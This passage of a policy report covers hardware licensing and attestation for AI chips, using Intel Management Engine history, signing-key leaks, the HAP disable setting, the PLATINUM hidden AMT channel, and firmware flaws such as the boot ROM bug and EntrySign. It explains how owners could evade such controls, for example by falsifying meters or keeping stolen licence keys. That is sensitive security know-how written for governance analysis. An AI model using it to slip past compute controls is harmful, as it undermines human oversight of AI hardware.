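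Different messages can require different numbers of signatures. A licence for an individual chip could require only one signature from any of several governments, so disabling the chip would take a refusal by all of them. This would protect owners from a single hostile government, but it would also make theft more damaging, because one stolen key would be enough to sign a licence. With the risks assumed above, a thief would have a 9.6% chance each year of getting such a key.

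Petrie and Aarne would also allow an update to change the list of signers or the number required. The group needs this power to replace a stolen key or admit a new member. If three of five signers can change the list, though, they can remove the other two. Requiring all five to sign would prevent that, but then the group could not replace a signer who had lost a key.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), another companion to Petrie and Aarne's report, describes "binding commitments" that might let states avoid a shared rule-making body. Each state would lock its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, on condition that its rivals did the same. No state could reverse its lock during that period, and others could verify it. States would renew their commitments before the period ended, so a missed renewal would give some warning that a state planned to leave.

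### Rules that nobody can revoke

Chip owners may fear what future signers will demand. One protection is a permanent baseline rule set that the chip falls back on when its licence or current rules expire. The companion reports compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, if the chips could confirm the cluster's size and its limited connection to the outside. It might also allow programs that the authorities had once approved as safe, such as a finished model running with its safeguards. If the authorities approved enough popular models, most chips that only run models would not need a licence.

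A baseline would also make a deadlock less damaging, because ordinary AI services could continue while the signers negotiated. Frontier research would still stop, and major states would probably not accept that for long.

The drawback is that nobody can force owners to install a fix for a flaw in the baseline. An owner who discovered that a large cluster could pass itself off as many small ones could let their licences lapse and use the loophole indefinitely. An approved model could also turn out to be dangerous years later. Petrie and Aarne describe a version that permits all work but at reduced speed, and note that the speed is hard to choose, because the licence has little force if it is too high and the guarantee is worth little to owners if it is too low.

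Designers could instead restrict what future rules may contain, but a principle such as "do not disadvantage particular states" is hard to express in code. A ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, is easier. Making updates voluntary would achieve this, because owners would install only the ones they liked. But the signers could not then force owners to install a security fix or accept a new restriction when a new danger emerged.

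### Intel's experience with renewable permissions

Intel has renewed credentials on ordinary PCs after a security failure. Older management engines could not issue their own replacement credentials, so a program called the Capability Licensing Service fetched them from Intel's servers. It normally did this automatically, but Intel warned that computers on a company's internal network might need special settings to reach the servers. Owners who did not update could lose access to some film and music services.

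The credentials used a group signature, which lets a machine prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine Intel devices without revealing which one. Intel could revoke a whole group, a single leaked key, or a key it had never seen, as long as it had a signature made with that unseen key. A regulator could use a similar method to let chips attest to their firmware without tracking each chip, although it would still need to identify chips individually to license them.

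Intel uses attestation similarly for confidential computing on its server processors. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the company adds corrected components to the set that customers should trust, and everyone involved must install them. In both cases, outsiders stop trusting a machine if its owner ignores the update, but the machine keeps computing.

Intel On Demand, which activated disabled features on server processors, came closer to an operating licence. Intel offered one-time activation and metered billing. The owner loaded a certificate into the processor's permanent memory, then a signed activation file. The processor used the certificate to check the file and then changed its own configuration, but the feature became fully active only after a complete power-off and restart. The processor could also produce one certificate listing its licences and another recording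 how much the owner had used the metered features, both of which an AI regulator would want.

The programme appears to be over. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. According to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, the newer Xeon 6 processors do not include it. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought. The commercial failure suggests that chip companies would be reluctant to add unpopular restrictions unless a government required them or offered access to new markets in return, but we can learn little from it about how secure the licences were.

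### Public logs of signed updates

A valid signature cannot show whether a manufacturer has secretly signed a special version of its firmware for one customer. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. The log is a public list of the hashes of all released files, and new entries can only go at the end. A device refuses any file that does not come with proof that its hash is in the log.

Most logs use a tree of hashes. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. Proving that a file is in the log takes one hash per level, or 20 hashes for a log with about a million entries. Changing or removing an old entry would change the hash at the top.

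Apple uses a log for Private Cloud Compute. A user's device sends requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in the log. Google's public ledger for its private AI service has a similar purpose.

A log could expose a government that secretly extended old rules for its own chips, if every chip required proof that the extension was public. The log's operator might still show one log to the chips and another to the world, so several independent parties would need to compare copies and sign the top hash. A published hash shows that a file exists but not what it does, so outsiders need the source code, or at least the compiled file, to find a back door.

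### When signing keys leak

Several companies have lost control of signing keys, and how much they could repair depended on where devices stored the matching public key.

In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two code-signing certificates from Nvidia and published them with the private keys. Nvidia had used them for Windows software, so the theft alone did not let anyone sign GPU firmware. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* reports that the certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers. Malware signed with the stolen certificates appeared within a day. They could be revoked because Windows can be updated to reject specific certificates, and Sophos later described one from the leak as revoked. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) noted that until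 Microsoft acted, administrators had to write their own rules to block the leaked certificates.

A theft from the computer maker MSI in 2023 was much harder to repair. Duo reported that the stolen data contained firmware signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 116. The hash of a Boot Guard key is stored in fuses, so no update can make an existing machine reject a stolen key. Alex Matrosov, head of the security firm Binarly, told Duo that such keys are "very hard to revoke or change". Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) reports that Binarly also found one of the keys on devices from HP, Lenovo and three other companies.

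Binarly found that most of the signing tools for Boot Guard and a related feature were built to read the private key from an ordinary file. This made leaks more likely, because anyone who copied the file had the key.

In 2024 Binarly disclosed PKfail, a problem with UEFI Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts after a PC's main firmware. Secure Boot's platform key controls changes to its other keys. Hundreds of device models had shipped with a firmware supplier's test key as their platform key, even though it was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and its private half had leaked. Binarly found the key while adding Secure Boot support to its own analysis software (Binarly, 2025). Manufacturers could replace the key through a firmware update because PCs keep it in rewritable memory, but each affected owner had to install the update.

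Another Boot Guard leak, this time without a theft, followed in October 2025, when the CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) warned that the laptop maker Clevo had included its private keys in the firmware updates it gave to customers. As with MSI, withdrawing the files cannot change the fuses in machines that already trust the keys.

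On an AI chip, a 3-of-5 scheme would prevent a single careless signer from causing this much damage. Fuses with room for spare keys would help the manufacturer recover if its firmware key leaked. A stolen licence key is harder to deal with, even if the firmware can accept a replacement. An owner who has the stolen key can sign new licences that name the old firmware as the minimum version, and so never has to install the update that would retire the key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit how many chips one stolen key could unlock.

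## The Intel Management Engine: its powers, its hidden setting and its critics

Only Intel can sign firmware for the Intel Management Engine, so the owners of nearly every Intel computer sold since 2008 have depended on what Intel chose to put in it. Some owners object, and critics have called the engine a back door for about a decade, which Intel denies. In much of the argument, people confuse what the engine can do with what anyone has shown it doing.

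### The engine as built

The engine is part of the Platform Controller Hub, the component that connects a computer's main processor to its storage, network and most other devices. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, by researchers at the Moscow security firm Positive Technologies, describes a major redesign with version 11. Earlier versions used an ARC microcontroller, whose unfamiliar instructions made the firmware hard for outsiders to study. Version 11 switched to a core based on the Intel 486 and an operating system based on MINIX, which began as a teaching tool. The new hub had three such cores. The management engine's core is always on, but Intel can disable the other two on some models.

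The engine's private memory ranges from 512 to 1,920 kilobytes, depending on the model. This is too small to hold all of its firmware at once, so the engine also uses a region of the computer's main memory, between 8 and 32 megabytes on version 14. Gehler and colleagues explain that the engine encrypts whatever it moves to this region and checks it for changes when reading it back, because Intel treats main memory as untrusted. The engine also has a protected clock.

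Only the kernel, the core of the engine's operating system, runs with full privileges. Each driver is supposed to access only the hardware it manages, and the kernel prevents applications from accessing each other's memory.

The engine can run while the main processor is off, as long as the computer has power. It has its own networking software and direct access to the network hardware, so it can communicate when the main operating system has crashed or was never installed.

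### What it does

Modern Intel computers cannot start without the engine, although some older ones could. It sets the hub's clocks, and it checks and loads firmware for other components, such as the audio and camera hardware. Its other functions vary by model.

| Function | What it provides | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Trust Technology | A built-in trusted platform module, used for disk encryption, key storage and attestation | Models that support it, unless the manufacturer disables it |
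| Content protection | Keys and licence checks for films and other copyrighted material | Models that support it |
| Boot Guard | A check on the computer's main start-up firmware | Only where the manufacturer has set it up |
| Active Management Technology (AMT) | Remote control for a company's IT staff | Business models sold under Intel's vPro brand |

AMT has caused most of the controversy. An administrator can use it to turn a computer on or off, see its screen, operate its keyboard and mouse, start it from a disk image elsewhere on the network, or list its hardware. This is useful to a company with thousands of PCs because nobody has to visit a machine that won't start. Intel does not offer AMT on consumer models, servers or its low-power Atom platforms.

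Content protection is more like the proposals for AI chips, because it restricts the computer's owner. A media player on the main processor passes a film's licence to the engine, which handles the keys. According to *Why Intel will never let owners control the ME*, neither the operating system nor the player ever has access to the decrypted film. This is necessary because the owner controls both and could use either to copy the film.

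### What it can reach

Intel and outside researchers describe the engine's reach differently. Gehler and colleagues write that it can access "a limited number of interfaces", such as network connections and general-purpose pins. The security firm Embedi wrote in 2017 that the engine had full access to the computer's main memory through its own direct memory access hardware, which copies data without involving the main processor. In Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key for Intel Security Fuses*, researchers who had studied the engine for years called its security architecture "highly reliable" but described its access to memory as unrestricted.

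These accounts may be compatible, since Intel's paper mainly covers how the engine is meant to work, while the researchers focused on what someone could do after taking control of it. An owner worried about a back door should plan for the researchers' account, especially as Intel offers its interfaces only as examples.

| Version | Computers | What is known about its reach |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 5 to 9 series chipsets | Its own connection to the network, and by critics' accounts full access to memory |
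| 11 | 100 and 200 series chipsets | All main memory, according to Embedi, and a position on the path of almost all data between the processor and other devices |
| 12 | 8th and 9th generation Core processors | Intel took privileges away from the start-up module, so that a flaw there would expose less of the engine |
| 15 and 16 | Tiger Lake and Alder Lake processors | The engine gives up the power to move the boundaries of its region in main memory, and Intel can switch off the AMT hardware on models without vPro |

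The chipset numbers come from *Intel AMT Stealth Breakthrough* (Evdokimov, 2017), and the version 12 details come from Intel's Black Hat talk. The changes in the last two rows reduce the damage from a flaw in one part of the firmware, but they offer much less protection against Intel itself, which signs all of the firmware.

Several common claims about the engine go too far:

- *Anyone can control any Intel computer remotely.* Remote control requires AMT, which most consumer machines lack. Macs with Intel processors had the engine but not AMT. Even on a business PC, AMT normally does nothing over the network until someone sets it up and gives it a password.
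- *AMT can read everything in memory.* An AMT user can work the screen and keyboard or start another operating system, but cannot read memory directly. That would require running code on the engine itself, which takes Intel's signature or a serious flaw.
- *The engine can read a computer that is switched off.* TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor* points out that a hard drive without power cannot spin, and that ordinary memory loses its contents. However, someone with access to AMT could turn the computer on first.
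- *Firewalls cannot stop it.* A firewall program on the same computer cannot, because the engine's traffic never passes through the main operating system. A separate firewall elsewhere on the network can still see and block that traffic.

The engine stores data in the same flash chip as its firmware, and the data stays there when the power is off. TechRepublic therefore understates the engine's capabilities when it writes that nobody could save instructions on it.

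### Why owners cannot remove it

An owner cannot install different firmware, because the engine's ROM accepts only code signed with Intel's key. Erasing the firmware doesn't work either, because the engine has initialised the hardware and started the main processor since the redesign, so a computer without valid engine firmware will not start.

*Why Intel will never let owners control the ME* argues that Intel has a commercial reason to deny owners control of the engine. If owners could change its code, they could make it release decrypted films, and studios would stop trusting it. According to the essay, Intel is probably under contract to prevent this. The evidence for a contract is indirect, mainly forum posts by an AMD employee about AMD's graphics chips. The commercial argument is stronger, because Intel advertised the engine's content protection as a way to get films that studios would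 otherwise withhold from PCs. AMD's processors contain a similar coprocessor that is locked in the same way.

Owners can remove part of the engine's firmware with me_cleaner, a volunteer project that deletes the modules a computer can start without. On older versions, this could shrink the firmware to 90 kilobytes, but version 11 needed at least 650 kilobytes. Positive Technologies found that me_cleaner's method for version 11 would not work on the server version or on one for low-power mobile chips. A mistake during removal can leave the computer unable to start. After some failures, the engine enters a recovery mode, and the computer may shut down about 30 minutes later.

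Some laptop makers, including Purism and System76, have sold machines with the engine "disabled". This makes the machines safer, because code that never runs cannot be attacked while the computer is in use. But the essay calls "disabled" an exaggeration, because the engine still starts the computer and a flaw in the remaining code could let an attacker in.

### The High Assurance Platform setting

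In August 2017, Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, researchers at Positive Technologies, announced that Intel had built a way to switch off most of the engine. Intel had compressed version 11's code using unpublished tables, which the researchers worked out so they could unpack and read the code.

They instead found the setting through software that Intel gives motherboard manufacturers for configuring the engine, copies of which had spread online. The software's configuration files included a field called "reserve_hap", described in a comment as enabling "High Assurance Platform (HAP)". Through a web search, they linked that name to a trusted-computing programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

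The researchers turned the setting on and restarted the computer. The computer still worked, but Intel's status tool reported "Alt Disable Mode" and the engine no longer responded to the operating system. They found from the code that this happens because the engine's start-up module prepares the hardware as usual, including Boot Guard, but then waits in a loop instead of launching the engine's other programs. It reacts only to power events, such as a request to restart.

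To test this explanation, they deleted modules that the engine normally needs. With the setting on, the engine did not crash, so it had evidently stopped before using those modules. They also searched the remaining firmware for code that could bring the engine out of this mode and found none.

| Part of the engine | With the setting on |
|---|---|
| Boot ROM and the bootloader after it | Runs |
| Kernel, its system library and the start-up module | Runs |
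| AMT, content protection and other applications | Does not start |

The setting therefore protects against flaws in most of the firmware, but not against flaws in the parts that run first. The researchers also found that the setting changed one bit in Boot Guard's policy, but they could not find out what the bit did.

Intel said that equipment manufacturers had requested the change to support a customer's evaluation of the High Assurance Platform programme. It said the setting had received only limited testing and was "not an officially supported configuration". The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) reports that the publication received the same statement, and suggests that the NSA might want to turn off a feature that poses a security risk.

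The discovery showed that a PC can run normally with most of the engine inactive, so Intel could have offered ordinary buyers a supported version of this option. It also showed that Intel had shipped a significant security setting without publicly documenting it. Outsiders learned about it only because the company's tools leaked and three specialists spent a long time studying the firmware.

The setting is much weaker evidence of a back door. If the NSA had a secret way into the engine, it would want the engine off on its own computers, in case a rival found the same way in. But an agency with no such access would want it off too, because the engine is complicated, has access to sensitive data and does little that a secure government computer needs. Positive Technologies favoured a similar explanation, that agencies wanted to reduce the risk of leaks. Since the setting is about as likely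 in either case, it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a back door exists.

A similar setting would be more serious on an AI chip under an international agreement. On a PC, it removes functions that some owners never wanted, whereas it would free the owner of an accelerator from the rules if the chip could compute without its coprocessor. A government that knew about the setting could use it while its rivals' chips remained restricted.

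### PLATINUM's hidden channel

In June 2017 Microsoft reported that a group of attackers it calls PLATINUM had used AMT to hide their communications. According to Threatpost, the group mostly targeted government bodies, defence contractors, intelligence agencies and industries such as telecommunications.

PLATINUM had a tool for transferring files to and from computers it had broken into. The older version used the computer's normal network connection, which security software could monitor. The new version used AMT's Serial-over-LAN, a feature that gives administrators a text connection to a machine. This connection appears to software on the main processor as a serial port, and the engine carries data between that port and the network.

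The traffic bypassed the operating system's networking software, so a firewall running on the computer could not block it. It could continue even with the operating system's networking turned off, as long as the machine was physically connected. Microsoft had seen the tool on only a handful of computers, all in organisations in Southeast Asia, and knew of no earlier malware that had used the feature this way.

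Microsoft and Intel jointly confirmed that the attackers did not exploit a flaw in AMT. Serial-over-LAN is off by default. Setting it up requires administrator rights, and each connection requires a username and password. PLATINUM must therefore have gained control of the computers by other means first. Microsoft did not know whether the group had then set up AMT itself or had stolen the credentials for machines where AMT was already in use.

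The channel was hidden from the host's firewall, but Microsoft said that its security software could detect the activity, because a program on the main processor still had to send data to the serial port.

The case is good evidence of what an attacker can do with the engine. It is not evidence of Intel's intentions, because Intel had documented the feature and sold it to administrators for much the same purpose, reaching a computer independently of its operating system. Secure boot could not have helped, because all the code on the engine was genuine. The designers of an AI chip that accepts remote commands would face the same problem. They could avoid some of it by leaving out any general-purpose channel, because a coprocessor that only receives licences and returns attestation reports does not need to transfer files.

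### The case for an off switch

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, called on Intel in May 2017 to let owners switch the engine off, a week after Intel disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass AMT's password. The EFF's larger complaint was that other modules could contain flaws just as bad. Owners had no way to inspect them, no reliable logs of what they did and no supported way to remove them.

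The EFF also objected to some of the engine's functions. One module could locate or wipe a stolen laptop. This might be useful, but the EFF thought each owner should be free to refuse it. (Intel had ended its own anti-theft service in 2015.) The EFF objected more strongly to content protection, which it said worked against the user's interests and should never come with the engine by default.

The EFF asked for four things:

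- clear documentation of the modules on each engine and how to communicate with them
- a way for customers to audit the code
- a supported way to disable the engine or, if that was impossible, a minimal version of the firmware that the community could audit
- for owners who wanted features such as Boot Guard, another small, auditable version that provided those features and nothing else.

Until then, it feared that Intel processors might be unsuitable for many kinds of critical infrastructure.

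Intel responded with two factual corrections, one of which was that the engine is in the chipset, not on the processor die. The EFF edited its post but said that its conclusions stood. Intel's later talk and white paper described the engine's design in far more detail, and the white paper mentions code reviews by independent third parties. These partly meet the first two requests, but Intel chose the reviewers, and customers still cannot read the code.

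The EFF published its post three months before Positive Technologies revealed the HAP setting, which was close to the third of the EFF's requests. Intel would have lost little by offering an off switch on most office PCs. Owners who used it would have lost protected films and remote management, and buyers who wanted those could have left the engine on.

The designers of a coprocessor that enforces rules on AI chips could let owners disable it only if doing so also stopped the accelerator, because the owners it was meant to restrain would otherwise turn it off. They could still meet the EFF's other requests, and would have more reason to do so than Intel had, since their customers could not opt out.

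### Accusations of a back door

In 2016 the security researcher Damien Zammit drew wide attention to the engine's access to memory and the network, and to the secrecy of its code. Steve Grobman, then a chief technology officer at Intel, replied that "Intel does not put back doors in its products" and that the products do not give Intel access to a computer without the user's explicit permission. Slashdot's *Is the 'Secret' Chip In Intel CPUs Really That Dangerous* quotes an Intel spokesperson as saying that the company does not share the source code but that the engine is "very secure".

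TechRepublic thought Intel had no malicious intent but concluded that the engine was "of course" a back door. It relied on a definition of a back door as a way around normal authentication. AMT as Intel designed it does not fit that definition, because it requires a password. The more serious accusation, that Intel or a government deliberately hid a means of access from the owner, needs different evidence, such as a secret password in the firmware, code that responds to an undocumented network command, or a leaked order to install either.

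Nobody has published proof of a back door in the Management Engine. Tom's Hardware's *Intel responds to China's call for an investigation into chip failures* noted in 2024 that security researchers had found none. This is some evidence that no back door exists, because specialists have been able to unpack much of the engine's code since 2017 and finding one would have made them famous.

Outside research cannot rule out a back door, however. When Positive Technologies studied version 11, no publicly known method could read the boot ROM in a finished chip, so the researchers relied on what seemed to be a copy in pre-release firmware. A programmer can also disguise a back door as an ordinary mistake. The engine has had serious flaws, which a later section covers, and the code alone may not show whether someone planted one of them. Intel could also sign special firmware for a single target, and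 researchers studying the public releases would never see it.

The accusation became a diplomatic matter on 16 October 2024, when the Cybersecurity Association of China published a post calling for a security review of Intel's products. Reuters (2024) describes the association as an industry group with close ties to the Chinese state. The association argued that if the NSA used the HAP setting on its own computers while everyone else's engines kept running, only the NSA would be protected. It also complained about security flaws, crashing processors and the remote-management controllers on servers.

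The post cited evidence that was already public and at least seven years old: Zammit's description of the engine, the AMT password flaw and the HAP setting. This evidence supports the claim that a compromised engine would be dangerous, but not the claim that the NSA had compromised one. The NSA also lost any exclusive use of the setting in 2017, when Positive Technologies published its location.

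Intel's China unit replied the next day that it had always put product safety and quality first and would discuss any concerns with the authorities. DoNews' *Accused of having product network security risks, Intel Corporation responds* (2024) reports that Intel also stressed its compliance with local law. Intel did not mention back doors in the part of the reply that Reuters quoted.

Intel had a lot to lose in China, which provided more than a quarter of its revenue in 2023. That year, after a security review, the Chinese cyberspace regulator barred operators of key infrastructure from buying memory chips from the US company Micron. Several Chinese state-linked agencies had also ordered Intel's Xeon processors for AI work. Intel had no public evidence that could rule out a back door, although the association had no proof of one. An American AI chip with a licensing coprocessor would meet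 the same suspicion in China, and its maker could not reply that the coprocessor was there only to help the owner.

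## Firmware flaws in management engines and what it took to fix them

Some flaws in a management engine's firmware let an attacker gain many of the powers that critics suspect Intel of keeping for itself. Intel and outside researchers have disclosed many such flaws since 2017. Firmware updates fixed most of them, but the updates usually had to go through each computer's manufacturer first. One flaw is in the boot ROM, so no update can remove it.

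### The AMT login flaw

In May 2017 Intel disclosed that a mistake in the login check for AMT, the engine's remote-control feature, let anyone log in without the administrator password (CVE-2017-5689). CERT-EU's *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service* lists firmware versions 6 to 11.6 as affected, so the flaw went back to about 2010. NIST's *CVE-2017-5689 Detail* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, since an attacker needed only a network connection to a machine with AMT set up.

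An intruder could then do whatever the company's IT staff could do. According to the EFF, this included installing a new operating system and, with some work, stealing the password to an encrypted disk. Even if nobody had set up AMT, any ordinary user account on a Windows computer with a certain Intel component could set it up and take over the machine. The EFF also warned that finding AMT switched off did not rule out a break-in, because an intruder might have switched it off before leaving.

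Intel wrote the fix, and each computer maker then had to release its own version. NIST's list of affected products includes more than 30 from Siemens alone, mostly industrial computers. In January 2022 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and set a deadline of July 2022 for updates, more than five years after Intel disclosed the flaw. The catalogue does not give the dates of the attacks, so it is unclear how many of them faster updates would have prevented.

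### Running unapproved code on the engine

The login flaw gave attackers only the powers of AMT. In November 2017, Intel disclosed eight more flaws (Intel-SA-00086; Intel, 2017), some of which let attackers run their own code on the engine. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, who had helped find the High Assurance Platform (HAP) setting, reported the first of these flaws, and Intel then reviewed the rest of the firmware.

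The most serious flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program copies more data than it has reserved space for and overwrites the memory next to it. Exploiting most of the flaws required local or physical access to the computer. One could be exploited over the network, but only by someone who already had administrator access. A successful attacker could run code hidden from the user and the operating system, or impersonate the engine, which would make its attestation worthless. Switching the engine off with the HAP setting did not protect against the researchers' flaw, because the flaw was in the start-up code, which the setting leaves running.

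The overflows in the engine's kernel came with version 11, which Intel introduced in 2015, but those in AMT went back to version 6. Intel planned no update for versions 6 and 7, which it no longer supported. It referred other owners to their computer's manufacturer for the update. The repair required both new firmware and replacement credentials from Intel's licensing service. Intel revised its advisory eight times in under three months, at one point changing the firmware versions it recommended. In May 2026, it still maintained a support page about the flaws.

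The repair remains incomplete on version 11 machines. Intel (2020) acknowledges that their chipsets have no hardware anti-rollback protection, so someone who can rewrite the flash chip can reinstall a flawed release.

### The flaw in the boot ROM

The engine has a circuit that controls which other parts of the chipset can access its private memory. On the affected chips, this circuit was off when the engine came out of reset, and the ROM took several hundred microseconds to switch it on. Until then, another component could read the engine's memory, or alter it while the ROM was using it (CVE-2019-0090).

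An attacker could use the gap only by controlling a component with a direct path to that memory, for example by compromising the component's firmware. Positive Technologies demonstrated the attack on a machine whose manufacturer had never locked its factory settings. Intel calls the locking step mandatory, but manufacturers sometimes missed it. Gehler and colleagues write that this was part of the reason Intel made the step more flexible in version 16 by splitting it into three stages.

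An attacker who got this far could take the chip's master key and attestation keys and load unapproved firmware. Intel lists ten functions that depended on the engine, though no single product had them all. The table shows how such an attack could affect six of them.

| Function | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Boot Guard | The computer starts with unauthorised firmware |
| Built-in trusted platform module | The attacker gets the secrets it protects |
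| Content protection | Film companies stop trusting the machine, with no way to restore that trust |
| AMT | The attacker gets company secrets and access to the company's network |
| Firmware checks for other components | The attacker controls those components |
| Power management on servers | The server ignores its administrator's limits, and its readings become unreliable |

The last row is the most relevant to AI governance. A coprocessor that meters computation would do a similar job, and a flaw like this one would let the owner falsify the meter's readings.

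Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* reported that most Intel chipsets from the previous five years had the flaw, and that nobody could detect the theft of a key. Intel corrected the hardware in later chips so that the protection circuit is on from the start. For older chips, it released firmware that blocks the known routes of attack. On one family, for example, the firmware blocks traffic to the engine before the engine sleeps or resets, and lets it through once the protection circuit is on. On two low-power families, Intel disabled a debugging connection through the USB port.

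These workarounds fail if an attacker can put the old firmware back. Intel compared eight chipset families and found that four had no hardware anti-rollback. On three of the others, it worked only if the computer's manufacturer had enabled it in the factory.

The flaw also undermines Intel's usual recovery method, which is to issue new credentials that only updated firmware can obtain. Anyone with the master key can calculate the version-bound keys of any release, including a corrected one. Intel accepts that it cannot recover securely once an attacker has compromised the ROM.

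Some security features remained secure because they did not rely on the engine. Intel's SGX, which isolates sensitive programs on the main processor, lost only its trusted clock and counter. Another feature, which verifies software as it starts, remained secure on computers with a separate trusted platform module. Intel says that a properly configured main processor can keep a compromised engine from accessing main memory.

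### Later hardening and the latest advisories

Intel has since made flaws in the engine harder to exploit. When a program calls a subroutine, it stores an address to return to, and attackers often try to overwrite that address. From version 15, the engine's processor keeps a protected second copy and compares the two. The ROM gained the same protection in version 16. Version 15 also places data at unpredictable locations in memory. Intel has also expanded its internal attack exercises.

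Flaws still turn up regularly. Intel disclosed three in August 2025 (Intel, 2025), three more in February 2026 (Intel, 2026), and another three in August 2026 (Intel, 2026).

| Advisory | Flaws in AMT | Flaws elsewhere in the engine |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A privileged user could read data over the network | A privileged local user could gain more control, or learn secrets from timing |
| February 2026 | Two flaws let someone on the network disrupt the service without logging in | A privileged local user could read data from the kernel |
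| August 2026 | One flaw let someone on the network disrupt the service without logging in, and two exposed data to privileged users | None |

This is a better record than Intel's in 2017. Intel's own employees found all nine flaws, and none of them gives an outsider control of the engine. The August 2026 fixes also cover Skylake, a chip design from 2015, whereas in 2017 Intel had already dropped support for engines six or seven years old. But six of the nine flaws were in AMT, a feature many owners never use.

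### AMD and EntrySign

AMD's security processor does similar work to Intel's engine. Intel (2026) counted 85 disclosed flaws in AMD's firmware for that processor between 2023 and 2025, against 12 in Intel's own engines. Intel has an obvious interest in the comparison. AMD found 72 of the 85 itself, so part of the difference may come from how hard each company looks and how much it discloses. But outsiders found 13 flaws in AMD's processor and none in Intel's engines.

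Intel points out that AMD's processor has more tasks, which would help explain the gap. Intel describes its own engines as built to authenticate firmware during start-up, which is hard to reconcile with the ten functions in its paper on the ROM flaw. The comparison also does not mention AMT, so it may omit the feature with the most recent flaws.

EntrySign was a flaw in how AMD's main processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out instructions. AMD issues signed microcode patches to correct errors. A signature is safe only if nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. Google researchers found that AMD's check used CMAC, according to the announcement relayed by Openwall (2025). CMAC detects changes made by people who do not know its secret key, but it is not a hash function. Every processor had to contain the key to run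 the check. Anyone who learned the key could construct different data with the same CMAC result, and so create patches that the processor would accept without AMD's approval.

According to Debian's *CVE-2024-36347*, an attacker needed administrator rights on the computer to alter how the processor ran instructions and to read protected data. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug* notes that patches loaded while the computer was running disappeared at the next restart. The article also warns that the flaw threatened confidential computing on AMD's server processors, which is meant to keep the administrator out.

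The flaw affected every generation from Zen 1, which went on sale in 2017, to Zen 5. AMD never lost its signing key, and the RSA mathematics was sound. An AI chip that used the same function to check licences would have accepted forged licences for eight years.

Unlike Intel's ROM, AMD's check could be patched, so AMD could replace the faulty function. But the computer has to install the new check before an attacker can load anything. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), updating the operating system is therefore not enough, and owners need a new BIOS from their manufacturer. Google reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD sent manufacturers a fix that December. AMD later added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors. The motherboard maker MSI announced an update for those chips in late April 2025, when one line of laptop processors still had no fix.

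### The same mistake in many products

Manufacturers often build trusted platform modules (TPMs) from the same reference code, published by the Trusted Computing Group, which also writes the TPM standard. In August 2026 the group disclosed in *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) that every version of the code up to 2025 could confuse one type of stored data with another. Someone with privileged access to the computer could exploit this flaw to obtain credentials for a fake key, then use that key to sign false attestations.

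Both Intel and AMD had built the code into their security processors. On the same day, Intel (2026) released fixes for versions 11 to 20 of its engine and for the related firmware in its server chipsets. Intel rated the flaw 6.8 out of 10, while the Trusted Computing Group rated it 8.5 on the same scale.

CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) covers this flaw and a second one, in which timing differences could help an attacker decrypt protected data. The centre began notifying companies on 20 April, 113 days before publication. It listed two organisations as affected, four as not affected, and 31 as "Unknown". Nvidia and the firmware company AMI were among the 31, so their customers could not tell from the list whether they needed an update.

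One software TPM, libtpms, was already safe from the first flaw because its developers had fixed a different problem in their own code in 2021, and that fix also prevented this one. The flaw remained in the reference code for another five years. A shared library can spread a fix as widely as a flaw, but only if the developers who write the fix contribute it to the library and everyone else adopts it.

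The Trusted Computing Group also gave the organisations that issue TPM credentials a way to reject fake keys before the TPMs were repaired. A regulator that relies on attestation could protect itself the same way, by changing its checks while it waits for owners to install new firmware.

### Management controllers in AI servers

Servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), which operators can use even when the main processor is off. Many manufacturers use AMI's MegaRAC software on their BMCs. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a MegaRAC flaw (CVE-2024-54085) that lets attackers bypass the login and has the maximum severity score of 10.

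An attacker who could reach the BMC's management interface, over a network or from the server itself, could take control of the server, install malicious firmware or damage the machine permanently. It is unclear how long the flaw had existed. AMI had repaired a similar flaw in 2023 without finding this one. Eclypsium confirmed the new flaw on several machines, including HPE's Cray XD670, a server built to hold eight Nvidia H100s.

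AMI had issued a fix a week before the disclosure. Server makers then had to adapt it to their own products, and operators had to take servers offline to install it. On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw to appear there, and gave federal agencies three weeks to act.

Checks on BMC firmware have failed too. In September 2025 Binarly disclosed two flaws that let someone with administrator access to a Supermicro BMC install unapproved firmware. One bypassed an earlier fix that Supermicro had made after a report from Nvidia's security team.

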